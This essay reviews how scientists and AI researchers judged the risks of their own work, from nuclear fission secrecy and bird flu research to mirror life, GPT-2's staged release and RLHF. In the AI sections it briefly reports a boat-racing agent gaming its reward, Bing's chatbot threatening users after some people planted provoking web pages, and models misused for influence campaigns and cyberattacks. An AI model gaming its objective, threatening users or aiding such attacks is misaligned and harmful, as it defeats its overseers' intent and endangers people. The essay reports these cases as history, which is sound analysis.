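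The plan still needed Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which refused. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the team expected others to publish first if they held back. They also wanted money to develop nuclear power, which might go to whoever was ahead. The proposal had come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia University group, and the French found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to it. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy. A mistaken American press release then led the French to think that others had already published the essential facts. On April 7 Joliot-Curie cabled: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

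The French also thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the only design anyone had imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium, but they applied that conclusion to bombs in general. The bombs dropped in 1945 used uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, and plutonium. When the French made this prediction, nobody had seriously considered separating out uranium-235, and plutonium had not been discovered.

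The French group's paper appeared on April 22 and estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists wrote to their government, and officials in Berlin held a secret meeting on fission a week later. British physicists alerted their government too. One group's refusal had undone an agreement among all the others, much as in the unilateralist's curse. Still, the French may have been right that the secret could not last. Many physicists had seen the possibility in January, and somebody in Germany would probably have measured the neutrons before long.

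### Did the later secrecy slow Germany down?

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon turned out to be excellent. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it secret.

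German physicists made their own measurement later that year and got it wrong. They gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, a rare substance they never got enough of. Weart thinks they could have corrected their error with Fermi's figure, and that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Ord gives reasons to doubt this. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite, the form of carbon used in reactors, in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. They might have paid more attention to Fermi, a Nobel laureate, but they already had access to the information. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper, written in May 1940, on what turned out to be the plutonium route to a bomb. The Germans had thought of that route themselves by July, so withholding the paper gained about two months.

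In June 1940 two physicists in California published a discovery closely related to fission without seeing its connection to weapons. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee check papers on fission before publication. Within weeks his committee was withholding all sensitive papers, with no government involvement. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

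MIRI's *New report* lists the conclusions of Grace's 2015 case study of Szilard. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.) She found that Szilard correctly made several important predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that bombs could matter in the war with Germany. She thought his efforts had probably slowed the German project, but that the delay may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

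Grace was also skeptical about Szilard's best-known success. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, and Roosevelt set up a committee. She concluded that this committee does not seem to have caused the later rush to build a bomb. Wellerstein gives most of the credit to British scientists, who decided in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and sent someone to persuade the Americans. He thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time even if Szilard and Einstein had never written.

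### Could the physicists influence how governments used the bomb?

By 1944 some physicists were predicting the arms race that followed the war. Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping the three countries could agree on controls. Churchill was hostile when Bohr met him. Roosevelt seemed to agree with Bohr when they met, but a month later he and Churchill signed a secret agreement to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance. In 1945 Szilard organized a petition against using the bomb on Japanese cities, but it may never have reached President Truman.

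Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarizes a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. They argue from these failures that only the person who makes such a decision can reliably affect it, and that expertise, prestige and access to leaders are not enough. Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that scientists need to understand the institutions they hope to influence.

One reader objected that Bohr and Szilard had far more influence than most scientists, and failed because the task was so hard. Luck mattered too, since Roosevelt died just as Szilard was about to get a memorandum to him. Vannevar Bush's career supports the reader's objection. Bush ran American wartime research, and Wellerstein thinks he did more than anyone else to get the bomb project started. Yet he had little power over what governments did with the bomb. He foresaw a secret arms race and pressed the Secretary of War and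 then Truman for international control, but he failed as well.

Even Bush's forecasts about the project itself were only partly accurate. In late 1942 he expected it to cost $400 million and to start producing bombs around the beginning of 1945. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, but the project cost about $2 billion. The scientists who set up the secrecy system also expected it to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

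### What were biologists afraid of at Asilomar?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus causes tumors in some rodents, and a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg could not rule out such an infection, so he postponed the experiment.

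In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, with the support of the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to pause some of this work. They worried most about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about adding DNA from viruses that cause tumors. Scientists kept to the pause even though, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes, nobody had yet been harmed and the technique had no practical use.

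About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They did not claim to know how large the risk was. They agreed to sort experiments by possible danger and require stricter precautions for the more worrying ones. These precautions included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the scientists it funded.

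The scientists could test some of their fears within a few years. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that researchers could not accidentally make the standard laboratory strain cause an epidemic. Another team tested one of the feared accidents by feeding mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and the mice did not become infected. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval.

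People still disagree about whether the pause was a success. Critics see it as an overreaction that encouraged public panic, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. But the scientists had no good evidence in 1974 that the work was safe. The pause lasted only a few months, and the rules that replaced it were easy to loosen. Collingridge would probably have approved, because a mistake in either direction was fairly easy to correct. Still, the early rules slowed some research, including research on cancer, for several years.

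The organizers deliberately left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was starting a secret program to use the new genetics in weapons. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes (*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, 2026) that technical talk dominated the meeting and that nobody discussed who would be affected by the technology. In his account, the scientists began to set rules only after lawyers mentioned their liability for accidents. The meeting also had little to do with the industry that soon grew out of the technique. Genentech, the first major company to use it, was founded two months before the NIH released its rules, which did not bind private companies.

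### A lethal result that the researchers had thought unlikely

In the late 1990s, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia were trying to control plagues of mice by making them infertile. They altered mousepox, a virus that does not infect people. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested someone might be able to make smallpox resistant to its vaccine.

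Jackson later described the team's expectations in the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. Their proposal had said that the altered virus might be lethal to mice, but that this was unlikely because the mice they had tested before were genetically resistant. Two committees reviewed the proposal, and Jackson said that neither raised any issue beyond routine containment. The committees were considering the risks of a mouse virus escaping, but the main danger was that someone would apply the result to a different virus.

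Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Jackson's comments give this some support. When explaining why the team expected no trouble over publication, he mentioned four earlier papers in which a similar change had made a related rabbit virus more lethal. The journal that published the mousepox work had printed papers of this kind in 1996 and 1998. The same papers could have led the team to expect a lethal virus, depending on how many were available when it wrote its proposal.

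The team asked colleagues and two leading experts on smallpox whether to publish, and none saw a reason to suppress the work. The Australian government did not object either, and the paper came out in February 2001. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that the government was partly concerned that other scientists might make the same change to a contagious virus without realizing what could happen. Some critics thought the paper could only help an attacker. Others thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and that doctors would need drugs against smallpox.

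Nobody is known to have used the result to make a weapon. US regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018, but the paper may have contributed little to this, because the anthrax letters of 2001 had separately given the government a strong reason to pay for such drugs.

### Would the bird flu papers prevent a pandemic or cause one?

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each showed that an altered form of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams wanted to publish their results.

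The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. According to the National Academies, the board recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out some details of the experiments. In January flu researchers paused this kind of work, and in February experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication once the teams had dealt with concerns about security and communication. At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted for full publication, though not unanimously. By then Fouchier had made clear that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died.

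Supporters predicted that health agencies would treat the mutations described in the papers as a warning sign if they appeared in birds, and that the work would help with vaccines. Opponents feared that an attacker would copy the virus or that it would escape from a laboratory. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observe that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety, and that leaving details out of a paper does little to make laboratories safer.

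Experts could not agree even roughly on the risk of an accident. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public-health researchers, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied with calculations that implied one such accident in more than 30 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of millions, mostly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used past accidents in other laboratories as a base rate, which Fouchier thought his precautions made irrelevant.

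The feared pandemic has not happened, and the benefits have not been clearly proven. Nobody is known to have misused the papers, and no known outbreak came from the altered viruses. Laboratories check new H5N1 samples for the mutations. But in 2024 the virus began to spread among American dairy cattle without the full combination of mutations described in either paper, and few people had expected cattle to need monitoring. By early 2025 about 70 people in the United States had caught it, most with mild illness. Knowing the mutations has therefore helped somewhat in tracking the virus, but it is hard to identify a decision that would have been different without that knowledge.

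The wider argument about making viruses more dangerous in order to study them became much more bitter after 2020, because some people think Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The New Atlantis reports that most scientists still favor a natural origin, while several US agencies lean toward a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. Until the origin is known, nobody can say whether the most serious warning about this kind of research has already come true.

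### Why did scientists turn against mirror life?

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses only one. For example, all known organisms build their DNA from right-handed sugars and their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins and of DNA.

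Chemists warned in 1992 that natural enemies would not be able to attack a mirror organism, but most biologists thought the idea too remote to worry about. About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria as one of the best. John Glass, who was there, told Ornes that everybody thought it was cool, and that the group included no specialist in immunology or infectious disease. The foundation then made two grants, totaling nearly $4 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025), to teams that hoped to design and build mirror cells.

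The warning about mirror bacteria came partly from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose forecasts Muehlhauser studied, was already looking into catastrophic biological risks when it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study them in 2019. Esvelt came to fear that mirror bacteria could cause unstoppable infections. In 2022 he took his concern to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford who had served on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists to look for a mistake in the argument, and none of them found one.

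Through 2023 and early 2024 a larger group, including Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, tried to prove that mirror life would not threaten humanity. Adamala became convinced that the danger was real and was embarrassed that she had not seen it. In December 2024 she and others published their warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes their conclusion that, without compelling, reassuring evidence, such organisms "should not be created". They made this recommendation long before anyone could build one. Experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*.

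They argue that immune cells might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, because these cells recognize many invaders by molecular shape. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack it, and most antibiotics would probably not work. If the bacterium could also find enough food, it could spread through people, animals, crops and the wild with little to stop it.

Skeptics question most of these steps. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, says that mirror bacteria would compete badly and not survive well. The scientists who issued the warning reply that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and that a mirror bacterium could be altered to use more kinds of food. Other critics point out that some sugars exist in both forms in nature, and that the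 immune system can recognize both. Computer simulations support the claim about antibiotics, but Ireland describes the evidence on immunity as less certain. Researchers could test the immune response with mirror molecules alone, without getting closer to making a living organism.

Several experts interviewed for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) stressed how far away the technology is. One did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. British physicists ignored Szilard in 1935 for a similar reason, which was reasonable because most speculative warnings come to nothing. But distance is a weak argument against deciding now. Refusing to build mirror life is much easier while few people have money or careers invested in it than it would be once a large industry wanted to go ahead.

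Banning earlier steps as well would quickly start to block useful research. Adamala would stop before anyone builds mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the structures that make proteins in a cell, because she thinks a mirror organism would be fairly easy to build once scientists had them. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make useful drugs more cheaply. He considers a living mirror organism far beyond present science.

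Szilard's solution, secrecy, would not suit mirror life. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* calls secrecy infeasible and destabilizing, because the materials and skills are available around the world. It recommends working openly with other scientific powers, especially China. An escaped mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as any other, whereas the atomic bomb gave the first country to build it an advantage over its enemies.

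By early 2026 several American funders had said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, but no binding ban existed. In March a United Nations scientific board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing. In July Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no group trying to build a mirror organism. In November Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect one, though mirror life was still hypothetical.

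### How much can anyone learn from a few famous cases?

Historians study these five cases because they became famous, so the cases cannot show how often scientists judge danger well. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got an alarming result, threw out their virus stocks and never published. If the stories are true, those researchers may have made the best decisions of all, but nobody can count how many there were. There is also no list of the many scientists who worried about an experiment that turned out to be harmless.

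Another problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was once we know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war. People who were told how the war had ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who weren't told did. Similarly, people who read Szilard's patent today know about Hiroshima, so they may overestimate how foreseeable it was.

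Documents written before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias. The mousepox proposal is unusually useful because it shows that the team had considered the lethal result and judged it unlikely. But it cannot show whether they judged badly. Suppose 20 teams each correctly give a dangerous result a 5 percent chance. On average, one of them will get that result, and critics will say that team should have seen it coming. Telling bad luck from bad judgment would require collecting many such proposals, including those for experiments that had no dangerous result.

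Harm may also still come. If the chance that somebody misuses the mousepox result is 1 percent a year, the chance of no misuse in the first 25 years is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent, so 25 years without an attack would not rule out a serious risk. The record for recombinant DNA is much more reassuring, because scientists have done enormous numbers of ordinary experiments since the 1970s without causing the epidemics that people feared at Asilomar. But that record covers accidents, and we can learn little from it about deliberate weapons.

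A warning is hardest to judge when people obey it. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, nobody will know for certain whether it would have been a catastrophe, and both supporters and skeptics of the warning will be able to claim they were right. The atomic bomb is easier to study because five major powers tried to develop it during the Second World War, so Ord can compare what each of them knew with how far it got. He still advises readers to treat this history as an account of a similar situation, not as an exact guide to their own.

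## How well have AI researchers judged the effects of their own work?

AI researchers' judgments are a fairer sample than the famous decisions about bombs and viruses, because researchers judge one another's papers thousands of times a year, and some of those judgments are now old enough to compare with what happened later. But these judgments are mostly about a paper's quality or its influence on other researchers. Evidence about effects on society still comes from individual cases, including OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 and the use of human ratings to train ChatGPT.

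### Can reviewers tell which papers will matter?

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 1,678 papers in 2014. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of them to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 percent. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and only about half of its choices matched the other's. If the committees had chosen at random, about a quarter would have matched. The sample was small, so the true overlap could be roughly 40 to 60 percent.

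The conference's chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was far larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that, as before, a second committee would have changed about half of the accepted papers.

Two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly, for example if both picked the papers with the most references. So Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, measured the correlation between reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers and the number of citations those papers had received seven years later (on a logarithmic scale). A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

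| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

The quality score, which largely determined which papers were accepted, had no detectable relationship with the later influence of accepted papers. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about likely impact were slightly more predictive, but their correlation of 0.16 with citations accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations best. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

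Reviewers were somewhat better at spotting weak papers, although the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. These figures probably understate reviewers' skill. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and such a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. Cortes and Lawrence also couldn't trace 584 of the rejected papers. If most of those were poor papers that nobody published, reviewers deserve some credit for rejecting them. Still, a researcher whose paper gets excellent reviews learns very little about how influential it will be compared with other papers at the same conference.

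### Can people or models pick the better project?

A researcher choosing a project has to judge it from a plan, without the finished work that reviewers see. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well people and AI models judge plans for AI safety research. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

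Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Afterwards, researchers from different pairs agreed 49 percent of the time, so discussion did not help overall. Agreement rose to 68 percent only for preferences a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these. That figure describes the clearest cases, and most real choices between projects are probably harder.

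Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody could form a considered opinion in that time. People who spent a week on each proposal might agree more, but many reviewers of real grants don't have that long.

In a test with 92 comparisons, each between two proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60 percent of the time, and most of the others were close to 50 percent. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and they often switched their choice when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few comparisons, each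 score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test is a poor guide to which model judges proposals best.

Models also fell well short of people at proposing their own projects. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in four areas of AI later wrote. The agents were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. The experts mostly thought these ideas were weaker, rather than opportunities that researchers had missed.

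### Why citations and expert agreement are weak evidence

Citations measure how much attention other researchers paid to a paper. A method that helps doctors find tumors and one that helps a government track its critics can be cited equally often. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations also miss use by companies and influence on public policy. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers gather citations. The models did badly, though its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of how good a project is.

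Expert agreement can also mislead, because researchers in one field tend to read the same papers and can easily overlook the same thing. The biologists who met in Virginia in 2019 agreed that mirror bacteria were an exciting goal, and none of them knew enough about immunology to see the danger. The researchers who scored proposals for TASTE never found out how the projects would have gone, so a model that predicted the results better than they did would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

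Neither measure shows whether the work did any good. The only evidence on that is how researchers' specific forecasts about society turned out, and there are few such forecasts.

### What did Wiener and Samuel each get right?

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In 1947 he publicly refused to give a copy of his work to an engineer who was developing guided missiles, but missile programs continued without his help.

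In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned that machines that learn could find strategies their designers had not thought of and act too quickly for anyone to intervene. People therefore had to be sure that the goal they gave a machine was what they really wanted. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* quotes his example of a machine that plans a war by playing war games. If the scoring rules were wrong, it could win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

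One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel published a reply four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

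Wiener correctly identified a kind of failure that researchers later saw many times. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat went in circles hitting the same targets, repeatedly crashed and caught fire, and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 percent more than human players. Samuel was right that the program had no will of its own and that people had supplied its goal, but that didn't prevent the failure, because they had supplied the wrong goal. He was wrong that somebody must tell a machine how to proceed. Nobody programmed the boat to go in circles, and Samuel's own program had found better moves than he could.

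Samuel had the better case on urgency. When he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), no machine was close to posing the kind of danger Wiener described. He did not change his mind later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, in comments from a computer file dated 1981, he praised an earlier paper by Wiener as level-headed, in contrast to Wiener's 1960 paper.

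Wiener's forecasts about jobs show how much harder it is to predict when an effect will happen than to predict the effect itself. According to Afflictor, he told a newspaper that robot factories would take over all routine production, and that the new tools would need 10 or 20 years "to come into their own". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he expected demand for purely repetitive factory labor to stop abruptly and for good. American manufacturers employed about 14 million people that year and nearly 20 million in 1979. Machines did replace much repetitive work, but slowly, and much of what remained moved to countries with lower wages.

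### Was Weizenbaum right about speech recognition?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote an early chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that researchers should not pursue a technology that met no pressing human need if they could foresee irreversible side effects. One of his main examples was speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was then funding.

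He expected the machines to be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford them. He could think of no important human problem they would help solve, but he could see a use for them in surveillance. Listening to telephone calls took so many people that governments could monitor only a few calls, and a machine could pick out the interesting ones.

Weizenbaum's fear about surveillance came true. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015 describe how the US National Security Agency turned recorded calls into rough text that analysts could search. But he was wrong about the cost and usefulness of speech recognition. Deaf people now use automatic captions to follow conversations, and people who can't use a keyboard dictate instead. In 2022 OpenAI released a free speech-recognition model that runs on an ordinary computer.

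His mistake about cost led him to dismiss the benefits to ordinary people and to underestimate how many governments, companies and individuals would one day be able to monitor speech. Someone who accepted his reasoning in 1976 would have been worried about the right thing, but would have waited nearly forty years for good public evidence of it. Even now, nobody has a convincing way to weigh the benefits of captions and dictation against the harm from surveillance, some of which governments would have carried out by other means.

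Weizenbaum's rule also depends heavily on researchers' ability to imagine benefits. Researchers who avoid every technology with a foreseeable harm and no obvious pressing use will tend to reject work whose uses depend on later inventions. In 1976 hardly anyone owned a computer, and no phone could run one of these programs.

### What changed when Redmon quit?

Joseph Redmon saw within a few years how people were using his work, so he did not need to forecast decades ahead. He and his colleagues introduced YOLO ("You Only Look Once") in 2015, when he was a graduate student at the University of Washington. The program finds and labels the objects in a picture in one pass, which made it fast enough for live video. In a 2018 report on the third version, Redmon asked what people would do with such detectors. He noted that the military was a major funder of computer vision and that his own funding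 came from the Office of Naval Research and Google.

In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, who created the object-detection system YOLO, announced on Twitter that he had stopped computer vision research "because I saw the impact my work was having". He cited military applications and privacy. Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published a fourth version of YOLO, and other developers have released many more since.

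Redmon's departure therefore did little to slow the method's progress. Single-pass detection might also have arrived at about the same time without him, since Wei Liu and colleagues published a rival single-pass detector within about six months. Redmon's free, easily adapted code probably helped spread the technique, but nobody can say by how much. Similar detectors also help doctors examine scans and ecologists count animals, so even someone who knew every military use could not have told from those alone whether YOLO did more harm than good.

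His decision is easier to defend as a refusal to take part than as a way to prevent harm. A person can reasonably decline work they think is wrong even if somebody else will do it. The decision may also have influenced other researchers, although this would be hard to measure.

### Was OpenAI right to hold back GPT-2?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text, but said it would not yet publish the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI chose a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and watching for harm between them. It acknowledged that other groups could copy the work, but hoped to give researchers time to discuss the risks. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity and complained that outside researchers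 could not study the model properly.

The full model had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of that size in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In August, only six months after OpenAI's first release, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

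*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse of its language model GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the credibility of the full model's news articles at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size. Withholding the full model after releasing the smaller one therefore prevented little. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's detector identified the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, which OpenAI did not think was accurate enough to rely on alone.

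People did misuse stronger models later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write posts and comments. OpenAI found no sign that using the models had gained the campaigns a much larger audience. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in cyberattacks on about thirty organizations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded.

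These cases confirm some of the types of misuse that OpenAI named in 2019, but they don't show that GPT-2 was dangerous. Its writing was too poor beyond a few paragraphs to be much use to a propagandist who could hire people cheaply. The absence of visible misuse is also weak evidence that the model was safe, since nobody could reliably recognize its text online. OpenAI had also concentrated too much on disinformation. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported that people had misused GPT-3 in ways it had not anticipated, or had not expected to be so common, such as generating spam for dubious medical products.

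Holding back GPT-2 was still reasonable given what OpenAI knew. Nobody had tested how people would use such a model, and a nine-month delay did much less harm than an irreversible mistake might have. But the critics were right that the delay also had drawbacks, particularly for researchers trying to find the model's faults. OpenAI sold access to its later models instead of publishing them, which is why it could find the influence campaigns and cut them off.

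### Did learning from human feedback make AI safer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model then learns to produce answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017, hoping to make AI systems safer. By the end of 2022, a version of it had helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

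Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had been worth doing. Many proposals for controlling more advanced AI also rely on people judging what a system does, sometimes with help from other AI systems. Christiano thought researchers had to get the simple version, RLHF, working before they could study how it fails or build anything better. When he started, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

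He accepted that the work had made AI more useful and so sped up its development, but he thought the effect was small. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI up to 2020 had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He also thought companies would have adopted the method anyway once it became profitable, and that training on good examples of conversations would have worked nearly as well for ChatGPT.

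Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disagreed. In his view ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had added the equivalent of about $10 billion to investment in AI, and most of its success came from human feedback. He pointed out that no independent laboratory had set up its own version of the training between the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and that of ChatGPT in late 2022. (Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.)

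Christiano and Habryka eventually compared estimates of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano estimated one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go mainly to the most ambitious projects. He also credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that the method brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without human feedback, so his estimate for the method would be close to zero.

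### Why couldn't they settle it?

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about what other people would have done without Christiano's work. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have used human feedback or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and that someone might have talked him out of it by arguing that the method would speed up commercial AI. There is no way to check whether such a conversation would have changed Schulman's mind, because it never took place.

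Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and it insulted and threatened some users. One commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without the kind of human feedback used for ChatGPT. If so, Habryka argued, the difference between the two chatbots showed how much the method was worth commercially. Others answered that Microsoft had probably just trained its chatbot badly. For a few weeks the comparison seemed something like an experiment, but it couldn't isolate the effect of one training method because the products differed in other ways. Bing's chatbot could search the web, which ChatGPT could not do then, and some users deliberately planted pages to provoke it.

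Another critic in the same discussion argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because somebody else would have invented the method anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that in most of science, the main effect anyone has is to make something happen sooner. The value of an earlier date depends here on both the benefits and the harms, which the work could bring forward by different amounts. If safety researchers gained five years to study human feedback, while companies adopted it only a few weeks earlier, the work could be good even if somebody else would have done it eventually. If nobody else would have, the harm would still have to be weighed against the benefit.

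That reply is logically sound, but it makes the answer depend on the size of the head start, and Christiano's own account gives reasons for doubt. He had hoped that more ambitious methods, in which AI systems debate each other or break a problem into parts for people to judge, would soon build on the early work, but those methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he expected. He conceded that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback and meanwhile worked on ideas suited to smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

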